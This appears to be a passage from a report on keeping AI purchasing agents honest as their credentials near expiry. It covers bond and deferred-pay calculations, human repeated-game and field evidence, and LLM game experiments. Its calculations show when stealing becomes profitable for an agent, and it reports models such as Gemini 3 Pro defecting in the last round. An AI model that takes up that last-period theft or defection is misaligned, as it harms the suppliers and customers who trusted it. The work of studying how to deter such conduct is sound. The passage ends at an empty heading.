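*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that sells a service under an identity that costs little to replace, as on a public blockchain. Its standing consists of a score for how well customers rate it and a measure of how much recent evidence supports that score, both between 0 and 1. Together they determine how much business customers entrust to it. In each period the agent can work honestly, earning a fee on that business and choosing how much to spend on quality, which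 raises its future score. Or it can take a share of the money it handles, pay a re-entry cost, and start again under a new identity with almost no standing.

An agent with a better reputation therefore has more to lose by stealing, but it can also steal more. Which effect is larger depends on a few quantities. In the paper's baseline, the agent can steal 70% of the business it handles, it earns a 6% fee, and re-entry costs 5% of the largest possible volume. Suppose that maximum is 1,000 a period and the agent values next period's money at 90% of this period's. In the limiting case where standing barely changes from one period to the next, honest work at full volume earns 60 a period forever, which is worth 600 after discounting. Theft brings in 700, minus 50 for re-entry, plus about 5 for the new identity's future earnings. The total is about 655, so the most trusted agent steals.

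A smaller agent handling 300 a period would get 180 from honesty and about 165 from theft, so it stays honest. Theft yields more above a volume of roughly 450, so an agent with these numbers would behave well while it builds a reputation and steal once its volume is high enough. If it valued next period's money at 95%, honest work at full volume would be worth 1,200 and it would never steal. Under the paper's general condition, temptation grows with reputation when the share the agent can steal exceeds its fee rate divided by its discount rate, which is 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6 at the original discount rate.

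The same thing could happen to the parts agent. If the association rewards a clean year by raising the credit limit from 300 to 900 while fees stay at 10 a day, theft becomes profitable. Credit limits should grow no faster than the income the operator stands to lose.

Gatta and colleagues also compare an agent that must restart from scratch with one that keeps its old identity and takes a bad rating. Keeping the identity generally makes theft attractive in more situations, because some of the reputation survives. So an association that only lowers a thief's score may deter theft less than one that expels the thief.

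They then add a stake, money that the agent locks up in proportion to its volume and forfeits if it steals. Suppose locking up money costs 3% a period. With the other figures unchanged, a stake of about 8% of volume makes honesty more profitable than theft at every level of business, provided the agent wants to continue. An agent that is about to leave for good compares the gain from stealing, 700 minus the stake, with a single fee of 60 for honest work. Deterring it takes a stake of about 66%, roughly eight times as much.

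Stakes also cost honest agents money. In the model, a larger stake never raises the quality an honest agent chooses and may lower it, because extra business is worth less when each unit ties up capital. When locking up money is expensive, a larger stake can also make theft relatively more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. An honest agent pays the cost of locking up the stake in every period, while a thief loses the stake once. If the cost per period exceeds the agent's discount rate, a stake of 100 costs a lifelong honest agent more than 100. In the limiting case, this never leads an honest agent to steal as long as the stake costs less than the fee it supports. Gatta and colleagues leave the case of larger stakes to future work.

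Their model has no last period, so the 66% figure comes from extending it. The figure also assumes that an agent immediately loses its stake after every theft. If that happened after only four thefts in five, the departing agent's stake would have to be about 83% of volume. Their formulas describe reputations that change very slowly, and the full numerical solution diverged from them when each period moved the score by a tenth or more.

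### Bonds

A bond still deters theft on the last day if it is large enough. For a theft of 300 with an 80% chance of detection, the bond has to be at least 300 / 0.8 = 375. Akerlof and Katz derive the same rule for a worker tempted to shirk, who must stand to lose at least the gain divided by the chance of detection.

The association has to keep the bond after the credential expires. If it returns the money on the last day, a theft committed that week will be discovered only after the operator has its money back. It should wait at least a fortnight for unpaid invoices and 30 days for evidence of copied price lists. It should also take 375 for each stolen shipment, because if a single theft forfeits the whole bond, an operator that has committed one again has nothing left to lose.

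Tying up a bond of 375 at 10% a year costs this operator about 10 every hundred days, or 1% of its fees. Wrongly taken bonds cost far more. If the association wrongly fails 2% of honest operators in each daily review and takes the bond every time, an honest operator loses an expected 7.50 of its 10 in daily fees. The association therefore needs much stronger proof to take a bond than to refuse a renewal. Requiring stronger proof means catching fewer thieves, so the bond has to be larger. With a 40% chance of detection, it would be 750.

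Firms spend a great deal on monitoring, even though demanding a larger bond, say 30,000, costs them nothing and should make monitoring almost unnecessary. Dickens, Katz and Lang (1986) put this puzzle to economists who thought bonds would solve the problem of dishonest workers. Something must limit the bonds, and Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, concluded that the most likely limits are legal restrictions on penalty clauses and the harm that harsh punishment does to morale. Software has no morale to harm, as far as anyone knows, but the people who run it do, and the law on penalties would apply to their contracts.

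An association that keeps forfeited bonds profits from finding misconduct, and suppliers compensated from them profit from alleging it. Akerlof and Katz set this problem aside by assuming that employers never make false accusations. An independent custodian would reduce the risk and keep the bonds safe if the association failed, but it would not help a two-person firm that can't raise the bond.

### Pay held back

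An operator that can't post a bond could build one from its fees. If the association holds back 5 of the 10 the operator earns each day, the fund reaches 375 after 75 days. The operator collects it some weeks after leaving with a clean record.

Economists studied this problem in people first. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how to keep police and inspectors from taking bribes, and suggested an entrance fee that the official gets back as a pension. Lazear (1979) argued that employers may prefer pay that rises steeply with age even when productivity doesn't, because older workers would then lose a lot if dismissed. Those workers earn more than they produce and would stay too long, so in his account the employer needs a fixed retirement age. This result is relevant to credentials because a known last day does little harm when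 the largest payment comes after it.

Akerlof and Katz found that deferred pay has a weakness at the start of a job. A new worker hasn't built up any yet, so if the job is no better than the alternatives, the worker shirks until the fund is large enough. This matters less for the parts agent. On its first day the operator has 990 of future fees to protect, and by the time those fees run out the fund should be full. The arrangement fails when the relationship is short. If the association retires an operator after 20 days, with a week's notice, the operator has 135 in the fund when it leaves.

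Their remedy is to pay a premium equal to the whole required sum at the end of the career. In the example, an operator with a clean record would get a parting payment of 375 on top of its fees, which is under 0.40 a day over 1,000 days, or 3.75 a day over 100 days. They also suggest giving newcomers work that is easy to monitor, which for a new purchasing agent would mean prepaid orders. If later employers can see why a worker was dismissed, the lost prospects count towards the total, so a refusal that cost the operator 200 in another market would reduce the required sum to 175.

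Deferred pay works only if the operator believes it will arrive. Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, apply this theory to police officers, whose pensions are large enough to be worth protecting. They also describe state and municipal pension funds as badly short of money, and an officer who doubts the pension will be paid has less reason to protect it. An association holding thousands of operators' fees would also have to earn their trust, and near the end of each relationship it would have a motive to find fault so that it could keep the fees.

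### Narrower permissions after notice

The association can reduce the temptation instead of raising the stakes. Once it has announced a retirement, it can lower the credit limit each day to match the fees the operator still stands to lose. The table assumes that the agent keeps earning 10 a day from prepaid orders and that complaints arrive immediately.

| Days of work left | Largest theft that lost fees still deter | Bond needed to keep the limit at 300 |
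|---|---|---|
| 60 | 480 | none |
| 40 | 320 | none |
| 30 | 240 | 75 |
| 20 | 160 | 175 |
| 10 | 80 | 275 |
| 0 | 0 | 375 |

Each day of lost fees adds 10 to the bond required, so an association could require bonds from operators that can pay them and taper credit for those that can't. If complaints take 14 days, the taper has to start 14 days earlier.

The taper works because the operator still earns fees on prepaid orders. If its income depended on credit, each cut in the limit would reduce that income and so require a further cut, until the limit reached zero, just as it does when suppliers reason backwards from a known end. A retiring agent may also need wide access in its final days to hand over order histories and supplier contacts to its replacement. Most important, a taper can begin only after the operator gives notice, so it does nothing about an operator that leaves without warning.

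### Liability that outlasts the credential

An operator that plans its own exit is hard to deter with any mechanism that depends on a date. A bond covers this case, and so does a legal claim that survives the credential, since a firm that stole in June can still be sued in September. Such a claim requires a verified legal identity behind the agent, which excludes anonymous operators and adds cost for honest ones.

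Collecting the money is difficult because a supplier won't spend 500 to recover 300, although the association could pool many small claims and sue once. If only half of all thefts led to a successful claim, the threat would deter the operator only if it had to repay twice what it took, and a court may treat the excess as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

If stolen goods were reliably recovered, bonds could be much smaller. In the version of the Becker and Stigler model in Olken's *Corruption Lecture* at MIT, an official who is caught drops to an outside wage and loses the bribe. If the same rule applied to the stolen shipment, with the same 80% chance of detection, a further penalty of 75 would be enough, because a caught thief would also lose the 300. The parts agent's operator needs a bond of 375 because nobody takes the shipment back.

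None of this works against a company with no assets to seize. A dishonest operator can run each agent through a separate shell company that holds 50 in its bank account and dissolves when sued. The association could require a guarantee from the parent firm or an insurer, and the insurer would then have to decide which operators to trust.

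## Evidence from people: repeated games, probation and renewable jobs

The operator in these calculations knows the exact day when stealing becomes profitable, and steals then. But the people who run real firms may miscount, dislike cheating or think the end is further off than it is. Economists have studied real people in the laboratory, where they can fix how a relationship ends and watch what happens to cooperation around that point. They have also looked for jobs and public offices where the threat of non-renewal disappears on a particular date, or applies to some people and not others.

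### Games with a known last round

Most of the laboratory work uses the prisoner's dilemma. Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 subjects play 25 games of ten rounds each. Opponents were anonymous and changed between games, so players could carry experience into a new game but not a reputation. If the subjects had followed backward induction, they would have defected in all 250 rounds. Instead, experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end of each game.

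A supplier who refused to trust anyone with a known end date would therefore have missed most of a profitable relationship with these people, but one who kept shipping until the last day would have lost money on the final rounds.

Selten and Stoecker explained the pattern with a theory of learning. Each player starts a game planning to defect in a certain round, then moves that round earlier or later for the next game depending on what happened. A player whose opponent defected first has a reason to defect sooner next time. Over many games, this could produce the same unravelling as backward induction without anyone reasoning backwards.

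Researchers disagreed for years about whether it does. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) point out that cooperation broke down earlier as players gained experience in Selten and Stoecker's experiment, while the first defection came later in Andreoni and Miller's 1993 experiment. Embrey and colleagues obtained data from five of the seven earlier studies that met their criteria and ran a new experiment. They concluded that as players gain experience, more pairs start out cooperating, but cooperation within those pairs breaks down sooner.

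These changes move the average round of first defection in opposite directions. Suppose that in early games half the pairs never cooperate, so their first defection comes in round 1, and the other half first defect in round 8. The average is 4.5. In later games, nine pairs in ten cooperate, but they first defect in round 7. The average rises to 6.4, which looks like growing trust, although the cooperating pairs now defect a round earlier.

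For credentials, this means that a long record of good behaviour under fixed end dates is weaker evidence than it looks. An operator with its first annual credential may not think much about the expiry date, but one that has been through twenty expiries knows what other operators did in their last weeks and what happened to them as a result. The shift with experience seems to be slow, though, and experiments in which students play for an afternoon don't show where it stops.

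Uncertainty about the end date helps sustain cooperation somewhat. In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end*, the experiment with signals five rounds apart, many players kept cooperating. In that game, unlike in most of the theory, either player might be better informed, and neither had chosen the date. An operator that is secretly planning to leave knows the date and chose it.

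### Random endings of the same length

Longer relationships give people more to lose, so an experiment on the effect of a foreseeable end has to separate it from the effect of the game's length. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) did this by pairing fixed games with random ones of the same expected length. In a random game, a die roll after each round decided whether there would be another. According to the *Description of data and command files* published with the paper, fixed games of two rounds were paired with random games that had a one-half chance of continuing, and fixed games of four rounds with random games that had a three-quarters chance. Single-round games served as the baseline.

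With a three-quarters chance of continuing after each round, a random game also lasts four rounds on average. In the first round of either game, players can expect three more. In the fixed game that number then falls to two, one and zero, but in the random game it stays at three however many rounds they have played. A drawback of the random game is that a quarter of games end after a single round.

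Cooperation was higher in the random games than in fixed games of the same expected length. Dal Bó also found that a longer expected future significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour, and that the size of the effect closely matched theoretical predictions. This is the cleanest laboratory support for rolling renewal, because the paired games differed only in whether players knew when the game would end.

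People don't always cooperate when a random ending makes cooperation possible. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* reviewed earlier experiments and found that subjects regularly failed to take full advantage of the opportunity. Its own experiment followed players as they gained experience and showed that cooperation was hard to establish even among experienced subjects. An association could get every number in the incentive condition right and still have suppliers refuse to ship or operators steal, because neither side expects the other to cooperate.

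*The impact of the termination rule on cooperation*, by Normann and Wallace, offers less support for random endings. It compared a known end, an end players were told nothing about, and two random rules, one with a high chance of continuing and one with a low chance. A 2004 draft of the study reported that the termination rule made no significant difference to cooperation rates.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Normann and Wallace's null result concerns average cooperation over the whole game, which a collapse in the last two rounds of a long game barely changes. In Dal Bó's four-round games, the end is always near. A random rule with a low chance of continuing also gives players little future to protect, as with the parts agent when its daily chance of ending rises above 2.6%, so there is little reason to expect it to produce more cooperation than a long game with a fixed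 end. A random ending probably protects cooperation in the final stretch, which is what matters to a supplier owed money on the last day, and does less for the rounds before it.

Players seem to know this about each other. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked subjects to predict their partner's next move. The predictions were generally accurate, and subjects expected behaviour to develop differently in games with a fixed end than in games with an indefinite one. Suppliers could therefore grow wary as a known end date approaches, even if nobody warns them.

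### Markets where the buyer decides whether to renew

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two players stay paired until the game ends, so neither can choose whether to renew the relationship. Brown, Falk and Fehr built a laboratory market around that choice in 2004 and varied the design in later work. Their market is the closest thing to an experiment on renewable credentials with human subjects.

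The version in *Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2008) had 255 students in Zurich, 17 to a session. Ten acted as firms and seven as workers, although the instructions used the neutral terms buyers, sellers and quality. In each round, a firm offered a wage and named the effort it wanted, from 1 to 10. A worker who accepted could then choose any effort in that range. The firm earned ten times the effort minus the wage, and the worker earned the wage minus a cost that rose with effort. Everyone knew there would be exactly 15 rounds.

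Participants kept the same identification number throughout, so a firm that liked a worker's effort could send that worker a private offer in the next round. A firm that felt cheated could hire somebody else, but that was its only sanction. Nobody could sue or take back a wage, and there was no public record of who had slacked.

Brown and colleagues used backward induction to predict that if everyone cared only about money, and knew that everyone else did too, effort would be 1 in all 15 rounds. The wage would be 10, the full value of that effort to a firm.

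The market did much better than that. Firms paid well-performing workers more than outside firms were offering, and a worker's chance of another high-wage offer from the same firm depended strongly on effort in the previous round. A worker who had supplied maximum effort was almost certain to get one. Workers understood that renewal and future wages depended on performance, and workers and firms formed long relationships with high effort.

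*Institutions and Contract Enforcement* repeated the 2004 design over 18 rounds and found the same pattern. Average effort was high for most of the rounds, mainly within long relationships, and dropped sharply in the final round, when the firm could no longer threaten to let anyone go. *Can Relational Contracts Survive Stochastic Interruptions?* (Linardi and Camerer, 2010) reproduced the basic pattern in two different groups of subjects, with high quality in private dealings and low quality in public offers.

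A rough calculation shows why the trouble came so late. Suppose a firm pays 50 for full effort, which costs the worker 18 more than doing the minimum. A worker who slacks saves that 18 once. If the firm then drops the worker and other firms pay 10 less for the same effort, the worker loses 10 in each remaining round, so slacking pays only when fewer than two rounds are left. The temptation was small compared with a worker's ordinary earnings, but the parts agent's operator can steal the equivalent of thirty days' fees, so its dangerous window runs to 37 days. The short end-effects in these experiments shouldn't reassure an association that lets its agents run up large debts.

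Two control markets help explain how the renewal decision affected effort. In one, the experimenters reshuffled identification numbers every round, so a firm could not recognise a worker it had hired before. Effort was much lower there, and it didn't drop towards the end, presumably because workers had no future business to protect in any round. The effort workers did supply came from those who repaid a decent wage out of fairness. In the main market, selfish workers had a reason to imitate these fair workers until the last rounds, much as a selfish player imitates Tit-for-Tat in the model by Kreps and colleagues.

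In the other control, the experimenters enforced whatever effort the contract named. Long relationships were much rarer, and firms didn't pay their existing workers a premium. People had evidently formed long relationships to deal with the risk of cheating.

The 2008 experiment also bears on operators that can leave one issuer and sign up with another. Ten firms competed for seven workers, so anyone who lost a contract could find another at once. The threat of dismissal still worked because new employers paid less, although Shapiro and Stiglitz's argument suggests it should be weak in such a market. Brown and colleagues suggest that firms may have expected lower effort from workers who switched, and they found that a firm's expectations of a worker rose with the length of the relationship. Long relationships were less common than in the 2004 market, where workers outnumbered jobs, but overall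 performance was no worse. By analogy, an association could keep its influence over operators even when they can join a rival, as long as rivals start newcomers on small credit limits.

*Institutions and Contract Enforcement* also tested a treatment in which a firm that hired the same worker twice in a row could no longer end the relationship, although the worker could. The first contract worked as probation and the second as tenure. Performance suffered badly. When firms could also pay a bonus after seeing the work, they used it in place of the threat of dismissal, which made up for most of the loss. An association that grants a permanent credential after one clean trial would be making the same mistake. Holding back pay, as Becker and Stigler suggested for inspectors, would be one way to repair it.

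Conditional renewal was easier in these markets because the firm learned the worker's exact effort at the end of every round. It therefore had no detection lag and never refused an honest worker by mistake. A supplier who waits two weeks for payment does not get such prompt information.

### A bank's probation period

Ichino and Riphahn (2001), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, followed 858 white-collar workers whom a large Italian bank hired between January 1993 and February 1995. The bank could freely dismiss any of them during their first twelve weeks, after which the law protected them. The researchers tracked their attendance for the rest of the first year.

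Days of absence per week more than doubled once employment protection began. *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, the published version, covers the same 545 men and 313 women and describes the increase as significant, particularly for men.

The study compares the same people before and after week 12, so it doesn't need a second group of similar workers. Absence jumped when the protection started. Ichino and Riphahn argue that it would have risen smoothly with time in the job if the cause were new staff relaxing as the wish to impress wore off, or gradually learning how much absence colleagues tolerate.

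The argument is good, though it depends on nothing else having changed in the same week. If new staff also finished their training or moved to a different manager then, the jump would include the effect of that change. But if the bank had already dismissed the workers who were absent most often, those who stayed should have been more reliable, and the true effect on a given worker would be larger than the one observed.

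The reasons for the extra absence are less clear. Some people may have been skipping work, while others may have come in with flu during probation and now stayed at home, which is better for everyone. The threat of being refused renewal affects whatever the reviewer counts, and honest people respond to it too. For example, an operator under nightly review might pay for a box of faulty brake pads because disputing the invoice would put a complaint on its record.

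### Temporary contracts

A job with an end date in the contract looks, at first sight, like the human counterpart of a fixed-date credential. Engellandt and Riphahn (2005), in *Temporary Contracts and Employee Effort*, found that people in such jobs put in more effort than permanent employees, rather than slacking. They used the Swiss Labour Force Survey, which asks about unpaid overtime and absence. Temporary workers were 60% more likely to work unpaid overtime. If 10 in 100 permanent employees did so, for example, 16 in 100 temporary ones would.

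Engellandt and Riphahn explain the effect as screening. Employers use temporary contracts to screen people, and temporary jobs often lead to permanent ones, so the worker expects a review when the contract ends and works with that in mind. This is the best field evidence for the earlier point that a one-year credential has conditional renewal if the issuer will renew it after a good year. The effect also varied between types of temporary contract, as one would expect if some offered a better chance of staying on than others.

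This study gives the weakest evidence of causation among the three field studies because it compares different people, and those who take temporary jobs may be younger, keener or more desperate than those who don't. Engellandt and Riphahn discuss this selection problem, but a survey can't remove it the way the bank's twelve-week rule does. *Anreizwirkungen befristeter Arbeitsverträge*, a German version of the study, notes that Swiss law gives permanent employees little protection against dismissal, so any incentive effect can count as a lower bound. The gap between temporary and permanent staff might be wider in a country where permanent staff had no reason to fear dismissal.

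### Mayors who cannot run again

Brazilian mayors can serve two four-year terms in a row and must then step down, so only first-term mayors face a renewal decision by the voters, at least for that office. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) measured how much federal money each mayor misappropriated. They used reports from a government programme that chose which municipalities to audit by lottery, not on suspicion of corruption.

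Ferraz and Finan found that mayors who could be re-elected misappropriated 27% fewer resources than those who couldn't. An earlier draft, Ferraz and Finan (2007), reported a larger gap, with 57% more misappropriated under mayors in their last term. On a common base, if a last-term mayor diverts 100, a re-electable mayor diverts 73 by the later estimate and about 64 by the earlier one. The direction was the same in both versions, but the size of the gap evidently depends on the analysis.

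The term limit bars some mayors from re-election whether or not they want to run again, so the researchers can compare them with mayors of otherwise similar towns who can still run. But second-term mayors differ from first-term mayors in other ways. They have already won an election as incumbents, and if voters vote out corrupt mayors, those who remain should be more honest than average, which would make the measured gap in corruption too small. They have also had four more years to learn where the money is and whom to pay off, which would make the gap too large.

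The gap was wider in towns where people had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish. The result for information could have gone the other way, since good information might make elections a stronger restraint and so widen the gap. A likely explanation is that mayors in their last term still fear exposure and punishment where newspapers and courts work. The prospect of renewal matters most where nothing else restrains people, so an association that has bonds, and members willing to sue, should see less difference between operators who are staying and operators who are leaving.

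### Where the two kinds of evidence meet

Laboratory and field studies both find that people behave better while somebody can still refuse them something they want, and worse once nobody can. The evidence comes from settings as different as a Zurich computer room, an Italian bank and Brazilian town halls, and the two kinds of study mostly have different weaknesses. Students playing for about 60 francs don't resemble mayors, but they can be randomly assigned to treatments, which the mayors were not.

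The experiments and field studies differ on when bad conduct starts. In the experiments, people behave well until the last few rounds. The field studies find worse conduct across a whole final term of four years, or from the week job protection begins. Part of the difference comes from measurement, since an audit of a mayor's spending covers much of a term and can't show whether the stealing began in its first month or its last. The students also had little to steal relative to what they could earn by staying in the game. Another possible reason is that a worker who gets tenure or a mayor who wins a last term has years of income ahead that no longer depends on their conduct, while the students were nearing the end of the game. The equivalent for the parts agent would be a credential that the association has promised to renew however the agent behaves.

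The studies also found a good deal of honest behaviour that renewal can't explain. Protected bank clerks mostly still came to work, and people in the market with reshuffled numbers still put in some effort for a fair wage. Last-term mayors have other jobs to seek and a local reputation to protect.

### Copies, resets and replacements

The findings should carry over best to the operator, because the decision to cheat is made by people who depend on their income. Even so, running many copies of an agent weakens the threat of refusal. A worker in the Brown, Falk and Fehr market could serve only one firm per round, so losing a contract put the whole round's income in doubt. A firm that runs a thousand copies of its agent under separate credentials loses only a thousandth of its income when the association refuses one of them. For the threat to be as strong as it was in the experiment, the association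 has to threaten the operator with refusal of all its copies.

Resetting an agent under a new name recreates the market with reshuffled numbers. In that treatment, buyers' inability to tell whom they had dealt with before was enough to produce low effort, without anyone having to act dishonestly. If operators can easily obtain new identities, suppliers will see the same low effort however often the association renews credentials, and they won't get the usual warning of a decline near the end.

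Probation also lets an employer find out what somebody is like, and replacing the model behind an agent defeats that purpose. The Italian bank could rely on what it learned about a clerk in twelve weeks because the same clerk stayed on afterwards. An operator can pass a year of reviews with one language model and swap in a cheaper one overnight, and the clean record then describes software that no longer runs. The threat of refusal still works on the operator, whose incentives haven't changed, but the screening has to begin again.

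Learning may also happen at a different speed with AI agents. Selten and Stoecker's students gradually changed the round in which they defected, each learning from their own games. A language model that keeps no memory between sessions can't learn this way. But its operator could notice in its own records that defecting in the last week is profitable and change the instructions for every copy that evening. A shift that took students many games would then reach all of the firm's customers at once.

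The behavior of the fair-minded students is the hardest finding to apply to AI agents. People who work properly for a stranger they will never meet again do so out of upbringing, conscience or embarrassment. A language model has only what it learned in training, and researchers have started testing how models behave in the same repeated games.

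## Experiments with AI models: known endings, random endings and long simulations

A language model earns no fees, but its training may have taught it to behave worse when it can tell its work is ending. Researchers have studied this by having models run simulated businesses and play the repeated games that economists use with people. The results vary widely between models, and some depend on the wording or layout of the instructions.

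### Ten rounds with an announced end

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The most relevant games last ten rounds. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 30 points each, while two who never cooperate earn 10 each.

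The prompt included the total number of rounds, the current round and what had happened so far, so each model was in the position of an agent that can see when its credential expires. Affonso labelled the choices with arbitrary letters so that a model couldn't pick one just because the word "cooperate" has positive associations.

The table covers some of the models and gives the percentage of games in which each cooperated. The percentages combine four versions of the prisoner's dilemma with six other games in which a selfish choice can hurt the group.

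| Model | Developer | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 70.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 35.7 |
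| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Affonso calls Claude Opus 4.6 a terminal cooperator because it still cooperated more often than not in the last round, when people typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time. Affonso calls Gemini 3 Pro a strategic exploiter, because it cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round nine and in none in round ten, and GPT-5 Nano an unconditional defector. Some models fall between these types, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose cooperation roughly halved in the last round.

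GPT-5 Nano would be the easiest model for an issuer to screen out, since it would fail its first review. An issuer reviewing Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro in round nine would have treated them alike, because their cooperation rates were within two points of each other, but in round ten the rates were 57 points apart.

Gemini 3 Pro's timing is the most profitable one against an opponent that copies its previous move. Cooperating nine times and then defecting once earns 32 points, while cooperating throughout or defecting from round nine onwards earns 30. The dangerous window in this game is therefore one round long. For the parts agent it is 37 days, because a stolen shipment is worth thirty days of fees. A model that has only learned to defect in the last round would stay honest for most of that window, while one that calculated the payoffs would be willing to steal at any point in it.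 These games can't show which kind of model Gemini 3 Pro is.

The incentive to defect was also small. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 30 points by cooperating to the end with a cooperative partner, and defecting in the last round would have earned it 2 more. It may not cooperate when defecting would gain it far more, such as a month's income.

### What the last-round figures mean

Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation fell from 100% in the first round to 57% in the last, probably because it was retaliating against opponents that had defected. Affonso tested the nine most expensive models only against scripted opponents, with one game for each pairing, and several of these scripts defect often or always. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. If these rates held in round ten, 57% cooperation implies that about 59%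 of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. On this reading, the model kept reciprocating and ignored the approaching end of the game, so a purchasing agent that behaved the same way would still pay a supplier who delivered on 31 December.

Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training, which uses a written list of principles, has led these models to value cooperation for its own sake. The models' written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But Affonso concedes that the models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to decisions about cooperation.

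It matters which explanation is right, because an operator's prompt could point out that defection in the last round can't be punished. A model that values fairness should keep cooperating when told this, but one that cooperated only because it hadn't followed the argument might defect. Affonso planned to vary the goals and personalities in the prompts but did not do so at scale, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

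The same data hint at how models would react to honest mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Google model, cooperated after only 0.3% of its opponents' defections. If a supplier's parcel went missing and a purchasing agent that plays like Gemini 3 Flash took this for a defection, the agent might stop paying that supplier for good, regardless of when its credential expires.

A smaller experiment also found a shift towards defection near a known end. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in English and Vietnamese. They also had groups of three agents play a public goods game, which the agents knew would last ten rounds. In each round, every agent either kept 10 points or put them into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied and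 shared equally.

The incentive to keep the points depended on the multiplier. At 2.9, an agent got back 9.67 of the 10 points it contributed, a loss of only 0.33, and if all three agents contributed, each gained 19. At 1.1, it got back 3.67, and if all three contributed, each gained only 1. Huynh and colleagues report that the agents' choices converged on defection as the games ended, and that the language of the prompt sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. An operator that translates its agent's instructions may therefore change how the agent behaves.

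### From one version to the next

Cooperation fell across OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for 3 Flash. Affonso describes the fall at OpenAI as 33-fold, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. The fall from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini is eightfold.

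Cooperation also rose or fell between versions of the same company's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.4 cooperated 25 points more than GPT-5.3. With only 56 to 90 games per model, the changes are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

A new version of a model can also behave differently in the last round even when its average behavior barely changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated at almost the same overall rate, 69.0% and 70.9%, but the newer model cooperated nearly twice as often in the last round. The change was an improvement in this case, but an operator that compared only the averages would not see it until an agent reached the end of a job.

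None of the repeated games described here includes a model released since mid-2026. Successive versions can behave quite differently, so the newest models from Anthropic or Google may not end a game as their predecessors did.

### Random endings of the same length

Rolling renewal replaces a known end with an uncertain one. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested this change on six models in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. They copied Dal Bó's paired design, with fixed games of one, two or four rounds and random games in which the chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters. In the prompt, they told the models which rule applied and asked them to play a student recruited for a research project.

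Mutual cooperation earned each player 65 points and mutual defection 35, while a player who defected alone got 100. So defecting against a cooperator gained 35 points at once and risked 30 in every later round. With a one-half chance of continuing, a player can expect one more round, so defecting risks 30 points to gain 35. With a three-quarters chance, it can expect three more, and defecting risks 90 for the same gain. A player who cared only about points might therefore cooperate at three quarters and would defect otherwise.

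Averaged over the six models, cooperation was 38% in games with random endings and an expected four rounds, against 24% in games with a fixed four rounds. Two other results weaken this as evidence for rolling renewal. Cooperation was also higher with random endings when the chance of another round was zero, at 33% against 16%, although that game is the same as one with a fixed length of one round. And cooperation didn't rise when the chance of continuing went from one half to three quarters, whereas the students in Dal Bó's experiment cooperated clearly more at the higher chance.

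Two of the six models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. The other four were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The table breaks down the overall average by developer, giving the average percentage of cooperative choices in each group.

| Expected rounds | Claude models, fixed end | Claude models, random end | Other four, fixed end | Other four, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
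| 1 | 31 | 81 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 31 | 83 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 36 | 82 | 18 | 14 |

The two Claude models got nearly all of the benefit, whether or not another round was possible. Claude 3.5 cooperated in all 32 of its choices when there was no chance of another round. A random ending made little difference to the other models, and over an expected four rounds they cooperated slightly more when the end was fixed. The reasoning models o1 and R1 defected in more than 90% of their choices under every rule.

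Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models were responding to phrases about the future in the prompt. If so, an operator might get better conduct from some agents just by telling them that their credentials are renewable, even if the issuer never reviews anything. That benefit would be fragile, because it would be specific to particular versions of particular models and nothing in the incentive condition would sustain it. The models tested are also old, the newest from early 2025.

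### A simulated market with a last round

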